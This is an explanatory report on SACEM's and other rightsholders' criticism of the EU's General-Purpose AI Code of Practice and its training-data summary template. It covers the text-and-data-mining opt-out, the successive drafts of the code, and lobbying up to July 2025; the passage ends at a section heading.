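# SACEM and creators' criticism of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

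## SACEM's opt-out and what the AI Act promised rightsholders, 2023 to mid-2024

AI companies can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission published the code, which includes a chapter on copyright, on 10 July 2025. On 30 July 2025, about forty federations of authors, performers, publishers and producers issued a statement rejecting both the code and the form companies must use to summarise their training data. The named signatories include umbrella bodies for authors' societies, but not SACEM, the French society that collects royalties for songwriters, composers and music publishers. SACEM had entered the dispute in October 2023, when it told AI developers that they could no longer train on its members' songs without a licence.

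### The society and its members' rights

SACEM (Société des auteurs, compositeurs et éditeurs de musique) is an authors' society founded in 1851 and based in Neuilly-sur-Seine, just outside Paris. It licenses its members' works collectively to broadcasters, venues, streaming services and other users, and pays the members the proceeds. According to SACEM's *2025 Results* (2026), it has more than 251,000 members and in 2025 distributed €1.502 billion, 9% more than the year before, to 663,000 recipients worldwide. Recipients outnumber members because SACEM also manages catalogues for international publishers and foreign societies.

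Under SACEM's *Statutes and General Regulations* (2024), authors and composers who join grant the society the right to authorise or prohibit public performance of their works. They also grant it the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit mechanical reproduction, "by any technology known or yet to be invented". In a brochure on AI from May 2025, SACEM says that, as a result, only the society can authorise an AI tool to use its members' songs. It adds that if a songwriter types lyrics into a chatbot whose terms of use claim ownership of whatever users enter, those terms have no force against SACEM.

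### How the exception and the opt-out work

These exclusive rights alone do not give SACEM a veto over AI training. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires member states to allow copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. The exception covers mining for any purpose, including commercial ones, as Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains.

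If a SACEM member's song is on a public website, with its words and music, a developer who wants it in a training set has to copy it, which normally requires permission. The exception removes that requirement if the developer has lawful access to the song. A developer who takes it from a pirate site needs a licence even if the songwriter has not opted out. With lawful access, the developer may copy the song without payment and keep the copy for as long as the mining requires.

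The exception applies unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner". For material that is publicly available online, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example. Once the rightsholder has made this reservation, known as the opt-out, the exception no longer covers the song, and the developer must ask for a licence and agree a price.

Lawyers and creators have argued over whether Article 4 covers generative AI. ADAGP, the French visual artists' society, objected that lawmakers never had such systems in mind. Paul Keller (2023), in *A first look at the copyright relevant parts*, thought the AI Act's explicit reference to the opt-out should end the argument, because it clearly showed that the legislator now considered the exception applicable. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, still wanted the exception's exact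 scope studied for each stage of a model's development. In its brochure, SACEM assumes that the exception applies and says that providers of generative AI may mine works they have accessed lawfully, unless the author has objected.

### October 2023

SACEM opted out of the EU's data mining exception on 12 October 2023, so that anyone wanting to mine its repertoire would have to seek its authorisation and negotiate terms. Its statement relied on Article L122-5-3 of the French Intellectual Property Code, which implements the EU opt-out in French law. "Our aim is not to ban AI, or to slow down its development," its chief executive, Cécile Rap-Veber, said in the statement, quoted in Complete Music Update's *SACEM formally opts out of European data mining exception* (2023). SACEM said the opt-out restored its members' exclusive rights and spared them from opting out one by one. It covers the members'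 works but not the separate rights that record companies and performers hold in recordings.

SACEM's authority to do this on its members' behalf is less certain than the brochure suggests. Wolters Kluwer's *AI data mining*, a legal commentary on the announcement, points out that SACEM treated its members as having already assigned it the right to opt out when they accepted its rules. On that reading, a composer who wants no AI company to use her work could be bound by a licence that SACEM negotiates. The commentary suggests that SACEM may first need specific authorisation from its members, and does not rule out lawsuits. The clause on technologies "yet to be invented" supports SACEM's position, although it concerns reproduction in general and does not expressly mention data mining.

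In 2023 there was no standard way to opt out, and crawlers would not detect an opt-out made only in a press statement. GEMA (2023), SACEM's German counterpart, required its licensees to attach a machine-readable reservation wherever they put its repertoire online, and ADAGP published a machine-readable file alongside its declaration. Numeum, the French technology industry's trade body, reports in *IP in the age of GenAI* (2024) that the main French collecting societies had also sent letters to most AI companies. It calls for common technical standards to make opt-outs unambiguous.

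On 2 October 2024, SACEM sent one of its letters to Pozalabs, an AI music company. In an announcement carried by The Manila Times (2024), the company described a training set of over a million sound samples made by its 15 in-house composers. If that description is right, the company did not need SACEM's songs. SACEM could not have checked this from outside, because only the developer knows what went into the training set. The same goes for companies that did use its songs. A rightsholder can prompt a model and look for output close to a known song, but that catches only the works the model imitates closely. A reservation made in October 2023 also could not remove songs from models that companies had already trained.

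The French Ministry of Culture's *Mission relative à la rémunération des contenus culturels* called the opt-out a notable advance but an insufficient one, and warned that its use on a large scale could make AI output less reliable and French content scarcer in it. SACEM itself treats the opt-out as one piece of a larger programme. Its May 2025 brochure sets out five principles:

1. AI tools should respect fundamental rights, copyright among them, which includes searching diligently for SACEM's reservation and honouring it.
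2. Rightsholders should get effective and complete transparency about the protected works that AI tools use.
3. AI providers should have encouragement to take licences on properly negotiated terms.
4. The use of protected works should bring fair and appropriate remuneration.
5. Breaches should lead to effective sanctions.

### What the AI Act promised

In autumn 2023, as the EU institutions held their final negotiations over the AI Act, creators' organisations wanted it to require disclosure of training data. In a letter to the prime minister, which the picture-industry association CEPIC published as *Let's build a world-class AI that respects literary and artistic property rights* (2023), 70 French professional organisations called the models a "black box" and asked for a detailed list of the works used and their sources. France had already expressed reservations about transparency duties.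 Two days after the letter, GESAC (2023), the Brussels umbrella body of 32 European authors' societies, called for both record-keeping and disclosure duties.

On 8 December 2023, negotiators reached a deal that placed two copyright duties on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, now set out in Article 53(1) of the Act. GPAI models, such as large language models, can do a wide range of tasks. Under point (c), a provider must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and comply with opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Under point (d), it must publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following a template from the AI Office.

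Point (c) requires a provider to look for the reservation on the song and respect it, and point (d) might let SACEM find out whether the provider has done so. Neither point requires anyone to take or pay for a licence, so SACEM's third and fourth principles have no counterpart in the article.

How much SACEM could find out depended on the words "sufficiently detailed", which came from the European Parliament's draft. That draft had asked for a summary of the use of copyrighted training data. The final text covers all training content, a change Keller welcomed because separating protected works from public-domain ones would have been unworkable. Observers had criticised the phrase as unclear, and negotiators added an explanatory recital in the last weeks. Under the final Recital 107, the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests "to exercise and enforce their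 rights", but it should also be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due account of trade secrets, for example by listing the main data collections that went into the model. The compromise wording that Keller quoted in December 2023 included the level of detail and the example of data collections, but not the clause on enforcing rights.

Keller thought this light duty was enough because high-level descriptions of sources should let outsiders judge whether a provider had lawful access to its data. That is plausible for lawful access, which often depends on the source as a whole, but it works less well for an opt-out, which applies to particular works. If a summary names a crawl of billions of web pages, SACEM learns only that the song may have been in it. Only a list of works would reliably settle the matter, but a provider could also defend a list of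 datasets as "sufficiently detailed". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) observed in May 2024 that the template would determine what the summary had to look like.

The Act left much of the decision to two later documents, the Commission's template for the summary and the code of practice. Every GPAI provider has to use the template. The code is voluntary. Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists, and a provider that does not adhere to it must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the rules for GPAI models, was in charge of both documents, and under Recital 108 it also monitors whether providers meet the two copyright duties. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* records that the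 Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and that the duties applied from 2 August 2025. GESAC's *EU policymakers reach agreement on the AI Act* (2023) welcomed both duties and urged that implementation turn them into "a concrete obligation of result".

### The Goldmedia study

In early 2024, while lawmakers were finishing the AI Act, SACEM and GEMA published a study they had commissioned from the consultancy Goldmedia on AI's effect on music creators in France and Germany. With the release, Rap-Veber called on the French and German governments not to oppose effective transparency requirements for generative AI companies.

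Goldmedia conducted the study from July 2023 to January 2024. It reviewed existing data, interviewed 16 people, including artists, scientists and software providers, and surveyed SACEM and GEMA members online from 30 October to 20 November 2023, starting less than three weeks after SACEM's opt-out. *AI and Music* reports 15,073 respondents, 9,377 from SACEM and 5,696 from GEMA. The sample is large but covers only 5.2% of the societies' roughly 290,000 members, and 46% of respondents were 55 or older. Members with strong feelings about AI may well have been more likely to reply.

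Of the respondents, 35% had used AI in their work, rising to 51% among those under 35. Some 64% thought the risks of AI outweighed the opportunities, while 11% thought the reverse. Almost all (95%) wanted AI providers to disclose their use of copyrighted works as training data, 90% wanted providers to ask permission first, and 90% wanted rightsholders to benefit financially. Goldmedia presented these points as statements to agree or disagree with, which tends to raise agreement, but the majorities were so large that more neutral wording would probably still have found majority support.

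The joint press release words the most quoted opinion figure more strongly than the survey question supports. Goldmedia asked members whether AI "could lead to" a situation in which creators can no longer live off their music, and 71% agreed. The release reported that 71% believe AI "will deprive them of their income".

The loss figures are forecasts. Goldmedia estimated what share of each category of music copyright revenue, such as streaming, television or background music in shops, generative AI would replace by 2028, using the interviews, other research and the societies' data for 2022. It then projected total revenue without generative AI, assuming that the average growth of 2017 to 2022 would continue, and subtracted the replaced share. This gave a potential loss of up to 27% of creators' revenues in 2028, or about €950 million, and about €2.7 billion in total from 2023 to 2028. The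 study did not measure income that creators had already lost, and even the 2023 losses are modelled. If the replacement shares are too high, so are the losses, and the shares rest largely on expert judgement from the first year after ChatGPT's release. The figures are therefore poor evidence of actual harm, though they are a reasonable statement of what the two societies feared at the time.

### SACEM in Brussels

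SACEM executives have repeatedly served as GESAC's president. Jean-Noël Tronc, then SACEM's chief executive, won the post in June 2020 (Legrand, 2020, *SACEM's Jean-Noel Tronc elected President of GESAC*). David El Sayegh, a copyright lawyer and SACEM's general secretary from 2013, became its deputy chief executive in October 2021, in the same reshuffle that made Rap-Veber chief executive (Cooke, 2021, *French collecting society SACEM appoints new CEO*). On 23 May 2024, just before work on the code began, GESAC elected El Sayegh president for 2024 to 2026 (GESAC, 2024). It re-elected him on 28 May 2026 for another two years. GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, also sits on GESAC's board.

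SACEM also belongs to CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies. An older SACEM profile of El Sayegh, from his time as general secretary, lists him as president of CISAC's public affairs committee. It is less clear whether SACEM itself belongs to BIEM, the international body for societies that manage mechanical reproduction rights. SACEM's statutes let its board delegate the management of those rights to another organisation, so a French member of BIEM might not be SACEM.

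El Sayegh's posts at both SACEM and GESAC make it easy to mistake GESAC's statements for SACEM's. At a GESAC event in the European Parliament, he argued that collective licensing was the best way to give AI companies legal certainty and creators an income, as GEMA reported in *Authors meet European policymakers in Brussels to call for urgent action*. SACEM is unlikely to disagree, but he was speaking as president of GESAC, a body of 32 societies.

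## Drafting the code and the template, September 2024 to June 2025

The AI Office opened the drafting of the code on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, including model providers, rightsholders, civil society groups and academics. According to the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and law professors Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard led its copyright work. In each round the chairs published a draft, discussed it with the working groups, collected written comments and revised the text. The drafts came out on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025.

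The chairs also met model providers in dedicated workshops in each round, because the Commission regarded providers as the code's "main addressees". The Commission's page mentions no such workshops for rightsholders.

SACEM's participation is unconfirmed because the drafts name the chairs but not the participants. There is slightly more evidence that GESAC took part, since in March 2025 it signed a joint statement whose signatories said they had participated in the drafting and commented on earlier drafts. They did not say which of them had done what.

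### How the copyright measures changed

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was deliberately light on detail. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added much of the missing detail, and the third draft removed some of it. The table shows what companies that signed the code would have had to do.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
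|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties | Reasonable checks before signing a contract | Obtain assurances from the supplier and test their plausibility; failing that, examine random samples | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the crawlers behind the dataset obeyed robots.txt |
| Piracy sites | Reasonable measures to exclude them, for example those on a Commission watch list | Reasonable measures to exclude widely known sites that infringe on a commercial scale | Reasonable efforts to exclude commercial-scale sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as piracy sites |
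| Opt-outs | Obey robots.txt; best efforts on other machine-readable signals | The same, with efforts proportionate to the company's size | Obey robots.txt; best efforts on other signals that meet conditions on standardisation or agreement |
| Publication | Publish how the company complies with opt-outs, with the names of its crawlers | The same, plus a summary of the copyright policy | Encouragement to publish the summary; reasonable measures to let affected rightsholders obtain the opt-out information |
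| Complaints | Encouragement to accept complaints about the use of works | Accept complaints about unauthorised use of specific works (small companies exempt) | Accept complaints about breaches of the code's copyright section |

Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, wrote that they had kept the core of the earlier drafts in a simpler and clearer form. Rightsholders thought they had weakened it. COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain and users' rights, thought so too, although it had objected that several of the earlier copyright measures were too broad. Its *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) describes the chapter's ambitions as considerably toned down.

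### The statement of 28 March 2025

On 28 March, the day scheduled for the round's closing plenary, a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders (2025) declared that it could not support the third draft: "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft." The statement's 39 signatories included GESAC, CISAC and BIEM, but not SACEM.

Their broadest objection was to the phrase "reasonable efforts". A developer that copies a song despite a valid opt-out cannot rely on the exception, however hard it tried to comply. The law firm Slaughter and May agreed, warning in *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* that a company training its models in the EU might follow the code and still be unable to rely on the exception.

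Fifteen rightsholder organisations had made a similar complaint about the second draft in January. Officials involved in the drafting replied that the rules had to be abstract because they covered many sectors, from music to text, as Kroet reported in *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says*. That justifies general wording but does not explain weak wording, since the first draft's commitment to "ensure" lawful access was just as abstract. The chairs gave a better answer in the third draft's recitals, under which the code does not affect copyright law or its enforcement. SACEM could still sue a developer that had followed the code, but it would have less reason to expect help from the AI Office.

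The coalition also argued that the new rule on third-party datasets removed any meaningful duty to check them. Under the second draft, a developer that downloaded a dataset scraped by someone else, such as a collection of lyrics, would have had to examine random samples if it lacked sufficient assurances about the data. Under the third, it could look at the supplier's website for information on whether the crawlers had obeyed robots.txt. CEPIC's *From bad to worse* objects that AI companies could now rely on self-serving statements from suppliers. Both drafts ruled out checking datasets work by work, so the burden of doing that cannot explain why the third dropped sampling. The chairs' introductory note gives no specific reason for the change.

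On lawful access, the third draft committed companies that crawl the web not to circumvent technical barriers such as paywalls and to make reasonable efforts to avoid officially recognised piracy sites. The coalition called this set of sites narrow and incomplete. Rättighetsalliansen's *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, a Swedish rightsholder response, adds that court proceedings are slow, which would leave many pirate sites open to crawlers in the meantime.

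COMMUNIA had argued the other way in *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), which said that a developer arguably meets the directive's condition by not using illegal means to reach a work. A duty to ensure lawful access would then go further than the directive, and only the EU's Court of Justice can define the condition. The code's third draft moved towards this reading. An official list shows a company exactly which sites to avoid, but copying from an unlisted pirate site would still be unlawful.

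#### Opt-outs beyond robots.txt

For music, the dispute over opt-out signals probably mattered most. A robots.txt file tells crawlers which parts of a website they should not visit. The website's operator, not the songwriter, controls the file. SACEM cannot write one for a fan site that posts its members' lyrics, and a song that is closed to crawlers on one site may be open on another. Crawlers can also ignore the file.

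*Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation* (Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal, 2024), a study for the French culture ministry, found that signals tied to a location suit text, while identifiers attached to the work suit other kinds of file. It also cited a September 2024 judgment in which a Hamburg court was inclined to treat a reservation in ordinary language as machine-readable, although the court decided the case on other grounds. If higher courts took that view, a developer might have to honour statements like SACEM's even where no robots.txt file repeated them.

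COMMUNIA reported that, at a working-group meeting in January, the chair defended robots.txt as the only technical solution in large-scale use, and therefore the only one that companies could fully commit to. That justifies making robots.txt the minimum, but it does less to justify the third draft's conditions for other signals. Companies would have to make best efforts to follow another protocol only if it either came from a cross-industry standards process or was state of the art, widely adopted by rightsholders and generally agreed in EU-level talks. AI companies would take part in those talks, so they could delay a new signal by withholding their agreement.

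The coalition said that the draft ignored other ways of opting out or treated them as optional. This criticism is accurate for signals that did not meet the conditions, but somewhat too strong for those that did. The draft preserved SACEM's right to opt out in any appropriate manner, but it did not commit a company to look for an opt-out made in a press statement.

#### Publication, complaints and place of training

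The coalition exaggerated when it said that the third draft had entirely removed transparency about compliance with opt-outs. Under the draft, companies would still have had to take reasonable measures to let affected rightsholders obtain this information, such as publishing it. COMMUNIA (2025) more accurately called this a milder commitment. The chairs also had some legal ground for only encouraging companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy, because the AI Act requires a policy but does not say it must be public.

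The third draft narrowed the complaints procedure in a way that would have hurt SACEM. Under the second draft, if a chatbot reproduced a member's lyrics, SACEM could have complained that the company had trained on them without permission. Under the third, it would have had to complain that the company had broken one of its commitments under the code, such as obeying robots.txt, and such breaches are hard to detect from outside. The coalition added that nothing obliged companies to resolve complaints. It did not mention that the third draft also improved the procedure by expressly allowing collective management organisations to complain and by dropping the exemption for small companies.

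Finally, the coalition wanted the code to make clear that the AI Act's duties apply wherever a company trains its model, as long as it sells the model in the EU. The first two drafts had included this point, which comes from the Act's recitals, but the copyright recitals of the third draft left it out.

Bruegel (2025), a Brussels economic think tank, supported the third draft's measures against infringing output and pirated sources but thought that even this draft unnecessarily restricted access to copyright-protected training material.

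### The template and the trade-secret argument

The AI Office developed the template separately from the code. Participants could not comment on the template in the survey on the code's first draft, as the form completed by COMMUNIA (2024) shows. They first saw an outline of the template on 17 January 2025 and had until 31 January to respond.

France already had a proposal. In April 2024 its culture ministry had asked a task force led by Alexandra Bensamoun, a law professor, to work out what rightsholders needed from the summary. She presented the report on 9 December to the council that advises the minister on copyright. The report lists SACEM and GESAC among its contributors and interviewees, along with Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The conclusions were the task force's own, but the ministry intended them to inform France's position in Brussels.

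Bensamoun and colleagues wanted the level of detail to depend on the legal risk. For material in the public domain or under a free licence, the provider would only have to list the website domains. For other material taken from the web, it would publish every web address and the date it collected each page. It would also describe how it had complied with opt-outs, identify the datasets it had obtained from others and name a contact point. It would say whether it had licensing agreements and in which sectors, but not with whom.

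The AI Office (2025) proposed much less. For each type of data, such as text or images, a provider would list the top 10% of the domains it had crawled. Small and medium-sized companies would list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever was lower. Providers would name a private dataset acquired from a third party only if it made up more than 5% of the data of that type. For licensed data, they would give only the total size of each type of data.

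If a song's lyrics appeared on a small fan site, the French template would give SACEM the address of the page and the date of collection, so it could check whether its opt-out was already in force. Under the AI Office's outline, the site might not be listed. If it were, SACEM would learn only that the company had crawled the site, not whether it had taken the page with the song. A few large sites can supply a large part of a crawl, so the top 10% of domains might well cover most of the content. A list of those domains would be more useful to a researcher who wanted a general picture than to a songwriter looking for one work.

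Some AI companies told the task force that a list of web addresses would reveal trade secrets. They cited Recital 107, which mentions trade secrets and main data collections. The task force answered that the collections were only an example, and that the recital also calls for a comprehensive summary. It compared training data to ingredients, which it said companies had to publish, and filtering and processing methods to a recipe, which they could keep secret. It also doubted that a company could claim secrecy for material from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

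In its March statement, the coalition similarly said that meaningful disclosure would take "little technical or financial effort" and that companies should not misuse trade secrets to hide infringements.

The ingredients argument is strong for public archives but weaker for a company that has picked its own sources, because EU law can protect the way a body of information is put together even if each piece is public. The task force accepted part of this when it treated the names of a company's licensing partners as secret. A full list of web addresses would also include pages the company later filtered out. The task force thought the company could then prove it had not trained on those pages, which would shift some of the burden of proof from rightsholders to AI companies.

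### Appeals to governments

The rightsholders' coalition's letter *EU AI Act*, sent to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, is undated. It still discusses the third draft and says the Commission hoped to approve a code by August, which suggests it was written in the spring or early summer of 2025. The 37 signatories included GESAC and CISAC but not BIEM or SACEM.

The coalition's tone was more conciliatory than in March. It conceded that the code did not change copyright law, but feared that companies would cite it in court as a guide to what the law required. It proposed temporarily removing the copyright section so that the rest of the code could go ahead while the two sides negotiated a better text. AI companies would still have been legally required to adopt a copyright policy, but would have had no agreed way to show that they had complied, which could have given them a reason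 to negotiate. The Commission kept the section in the code.

The coalition also asked for a separate consultation on the text of the template. Earlier participants had commented on an outline, and the coalition wanted to see the wording before the Commission adopted it. The Commission had by then received more than 430 responses to a general consultation in 2024, and according to its *General FAQ*, the final template also reflects comments from 111 stakeholders, including rightsholder organisations.

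The French Senate's European affairs committee took up most of these complaints on 14 May. The Senate's *Political Opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) urges the Commission not to endorse a code that falls short of the AI Act. The committee rejected "reasonable efforts" and wanted an opt-out technology other than robots.txt. It also regretted that stakeholders had seen only fragments of the template. Like Bensamoun, it demanded web addresses and collection dates.

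The opinion matters more as a political signal than as legal analysis. The committee asserted that data, unlike algorithms, has no trade-secret protection, a broader claim than any Bensamoun's task force had made. It also confused the directive's two data mining exceptions, since rightsholders cannot opt out of scientific mining by research organisations.

The French Coalition for Cultural Diversity also protested that spring, saying the third draft turned strict obligations into promises of best efforts. It called on the French authorities to change the direction of the European talks. Its statement does not list the coalition's members, so it is not evidence of SACEM's position.

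### SACEM's letter of 18 June 2025

SACEM's chief executive, Cécile Rap-Veber, signed a letter to the culture minister, Rachida Dati, on 18 June, alongside the heads of 17 other French organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and producers. The letter responds to a newer draft report for the ministry on payment for cultural content used by AI, and does not mention the code. Bensamoun again wrote the report's legal part. Dati and the minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, had just opened talks between AI developers and rightsholders.

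The signatories first endorsed the report's view that the market should rest on freedom of contract. Rightsholders would keep the power to consent or refuse, and could license their works individually or through collective management. The signatories also wanted to allow for differences between sectors, and hoped that France would promote a licensing system at European level.

On enforcement, the signatories wrote that the limits of existing law were by now well known and that some of the report's remedies would not require reopening EU legislation. They singled out two for use in court. The first was a presumption of use. If a rightsholder produced a set of indications that a company had used its work, the court would presume that it had, unless the company proved otherwise. The second was an order requiring a company to disclose evidence. According to the letter, these tools could significantly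 reduce the risk that the transparency duty in Article 53(1)(d) would be ineffective. The signatories said that the rights to property and to an effective remedy were at stake, and called the proposals proportionate.

Four press publishers' associations had sent Dati a letter with much of the same wording five days earlier, so the rightsholders had probably coordinated. The press publishers wanted the remedies that did not depend on EU reform written into French law as soon as possible. SACEM and its co-signatories more cautiously asked the government to consider, discuss and refine the proposals, and suggested that some might be included in the European Parliament's forthcoming report on AI and copyright.

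The letter came five weeks before the Commission published the final template, so SACEM was already preparing for a summary that lacked the detail it needed. Taking the question to court would also weaken the trade-secret objection, since a judge can examine evidence that a company would not publish. But a rightsholder would still need some indications of use to trigger the presumption, and these would be harder to find if the summary revealed little.

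## The final texts and the coalition's rejection of them, July 2025

Between 10 and 24 July 2025, the Commission published the code, guidelines on which models and companies the GPAI rules cover, and the template. The code included much of the firmer wording rightsholders had asked for but dropped the remaining checks on third-party datasets. Rightsholders got very little in the template, which was published nine days before the duties took effect.

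The guidelines matter to SACEM mainly because they help decide whether a music generator counts as a GPAI model. As PPC Land summarised the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Music is not on that list, and although the criterion is only indicative, a company whose model generates only music may not have to produce a copyright policy or a summary.

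### The copyright chapter

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) divides the chapter's single commitment, to draw up and carry out a copyright policy, into five measures.

| Measure | Commitments | Encouragement only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Policy | Describe the policy in one document, keep it up to date and assign responsibility for it | Publish a summary |
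| 1.2 Lawful crawling | Do not circumvent paywalls or other technical barriers; exclude sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers | None |
| 1.3 Opt-outs | Obey robots.txt; follow other machine-readable signals that meet the code's conditions; publish details of crawlers and opt-out measures, with automatic notice of changes | Help develop new opt-out standards; keep an opt-out from harming a site's indexing in the company's own search engine |
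| 1.4 Infringing output | Use proportionate technical safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces training content; prohibit infringing uses in the terms of use, or warn users if the model is open source | None |
| 1.5 Complaints | Name a contact; accept complaints about breaches of the chapter, including from collective management organisations; act on them diligently and within a reasonable time | None |

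The final code drops the phrases "reasonable efforts" and "best efforts", which were the coalition's broadest objection in March. A signatory whose crawler ignores robots.txt now breaks its commitment, however hard it tried to comply. The European Writers' Council's *EWC'S Position on the GPAI Code of Practice and the Template* (2025) welcomes the stricter wording, though it otherwise calls the code a self-service buffet for AI companies. Signatories must also publish how they comply with opt-outs, whereas the third draft would have let them inform rightsholders another way.

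In the final code, companies commit to keeping a copyright policy up to date and are encouraged to publish a summary of it. The encouragement dates from the third draft. IPWatchdog's *European Musicians Object to Path of EU AI Act Implementation* mistakenly criticized the chapter by contrasting earlier drafts, in which companies would "commit" to keeping the policy up to date, with a final code that merely encourages them to publish a summary.

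The final chapter does weaken the rules on third-party datasets. Measures 1.2 and 1.3 apply when a company crawls the web itself or has someone do so on its behalf. A company that downloads a collection of lyrics scraped years ago by an unrelated party no longer has to make even the light check in the third draft. The chapter instead states that copyright law still applies to such material. SACEM could therefore sue the company for ignoring an opt-out, but it would struggle to use the complaints procedure, because complaints must concern a breach of the code and the code contains no commitment to check the collection.

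The European Writers' Council also feared that, because the code excludes only "commercial scale" piracy sites, companies could treat the others as permitted. Copying from an unlisted pirate site is still unlawful, but it would not breach Measure 1.2.

The code's conditions for opt-out signals other than robots.txt are much the same as in the March draft, and companies that sign it still do not commit to looking for a declaration like SACEM's.

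The measure on output replaced an earlier one on "memorisation", meaning a model's ability to store passages from its training data. COMMUNIA reported that the chair had reconsidered the earlier measure because memorisation is a technical term with no legal definition. SACEM can check a chatbot's output from outside the company and complain that the safeguards failed if it reproduces a member's lyrics, although a single failure would not prove that they were inadequate. But a filter that blocks lyrics does nothing about training that has already happened, and it removes one of the few signs that a company trained on the song.

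### What companies must put in the summary

The template has three parts. In the first, the company identifies itself and its model and ticks a box for the amount of each type of data. The ranges are broad, and the middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The company also gives the date of its latest data and describes the languages and types of content, such as fiction, news or musical recordings.

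The second part covers the sources of the data:

- **Public datasets:** The company names and links to every large one. A dataset is large if it exceeds 3% of all the public datasets of one type, such as text or audio, that the company used. A general description is enough for the rest.
- **Licensed data:** The company states whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders and for which types of data.
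- **Other private datasets:** It names the main ones only if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describes their content in general terms.
- **Crawled data:** It gives the names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers, the months in which collection began and ended, the kinds of website and a list of the top domains.
- **User data:** It states whether it trained on users' prompts or on data from its other services, and describes those services.
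- **Synthetic data:** It identifies the AI models that generated the data.
- **Anything else:** It describes other sources, such as books it has scanned itself.

In the third part, the company describes how it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. If it obtained datasets from others, it must also state, where applicable, which opt-out signals those suppliers honoured. This requirement makes up for some of what the code lost, although having the company describe its suppliers' compliance is a weaker safeguard than having it check.

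The final template keeps the thresholds for listing domains from the AI Office's January outline. Companies must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from each, while small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Unlike the outline, the final template does not require companies to give the size of their licensed data or name every private dataset above a fixed share.

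The 10% rule is not clearly too lenient, since Open Future (2024), a civil society organisation, had asked in September 2024 for the top 5% or 100,000 domains. But Open Future wanted a weighted list showing how much each domain contributed, and for many crawls 100,000 domains would be far more than the top 10%.

### A hypothetical search

Suppose a composer who belongs to SACEM posts her lyrics on her website. A large AI company crawls 50,000 domains, including hers, and trains a model on content from all of them. The company has to list only the 5,000 domains that supplied the most content. Her site has only a few pages of text and ranks 30,000th, so it is not listed.

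She cannot conclude that the company did not use her lyrics, because the list also omits 45,000 domains that it did use. If the company were small, it would list 1,000 domains and omit 49,000.

She does learn from the summary the crawler's name and when it was active. If she has kept her web server's records, she can check whether it visited her site and which pages it fetched. This could be the most useful information for her, but a visit does not prove the company trained on the page. She can also see which opt-out signals the company claims to follow. If the collection period runs from 2022 to 2025, she still cannot tell whether the company copied her lyrics before or after SACEM's opt-out.

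The list gives domains only in the form "example.com", so a songwriter who kept her lyrics on a page of a large blogging platform would see the platform's name but nothing about her page.

She would have a better chance of tracing her lyrics if the company had taken them from a public archive such as Common Crawl instead of crawling her site itself. The company would have to name the archive if it were a large source, and she could look for her page there. But if the company had used only part of the archive, it would just have to explain its general approach to choosing that part.

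A rightsholder can ask a company whether it trained on protected content from an unlisted domain. The European Commission's explanatory notice recommends that the company answer, but the company is free to refuse. The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will not check whether the company used a particular song, and the notice refers rightsholders to mediation and the courts for that.

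### The "Stay True to the Act" campaign

Musicians began a public campaign before the template was finished. On 15 July, 31 artists from countries including Poland, France, Finland, Spain, Romania and Portugal released videos under the slogan "Stay True to the Act". They wanted control over the use of their work, payment for it and transparency from AI companies. Justyna Steczkowska, who represented Poland at Eurovision in 2025, said that artists should have the right to know whether companies had trained on their work and the right to refuse, according to IFPI's *European artists unite in powerful campaign urging policymakers* (2025). The law already gave them a form of the right to refuse, through the opt-out, but the template published nine days later did not give them the right to know whether their work had been used.

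IFPI, the international trade body for record companies, handled much of the campaign's publicity, issuing the press releases and giving its Brussels office as the contact. It also publicised an event in the European Parliament on 20 May, which IFPI's *Creators and industry leaders rally for faithful implementation of AI regulation* (2025) presents as part of the wider creative sector's campaign. The speakers included ABBA's Björn Ulvaeus, who is president of CISAC, and the heads of Universal Music France and the publisher Actes Sud. IPWatchdog attributed the coalition's March statement to "Stay True to the Act", which suggests that the coalition used the campaign to present itself to the public.

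Euronews (2025) counted 17 Portuguese musicians among the artists, more than half the total, so the group was not a cross-section of European musicians. IFPI's announcements contain no sign that SACEM helped run the campaign.

### The statement of 30 July

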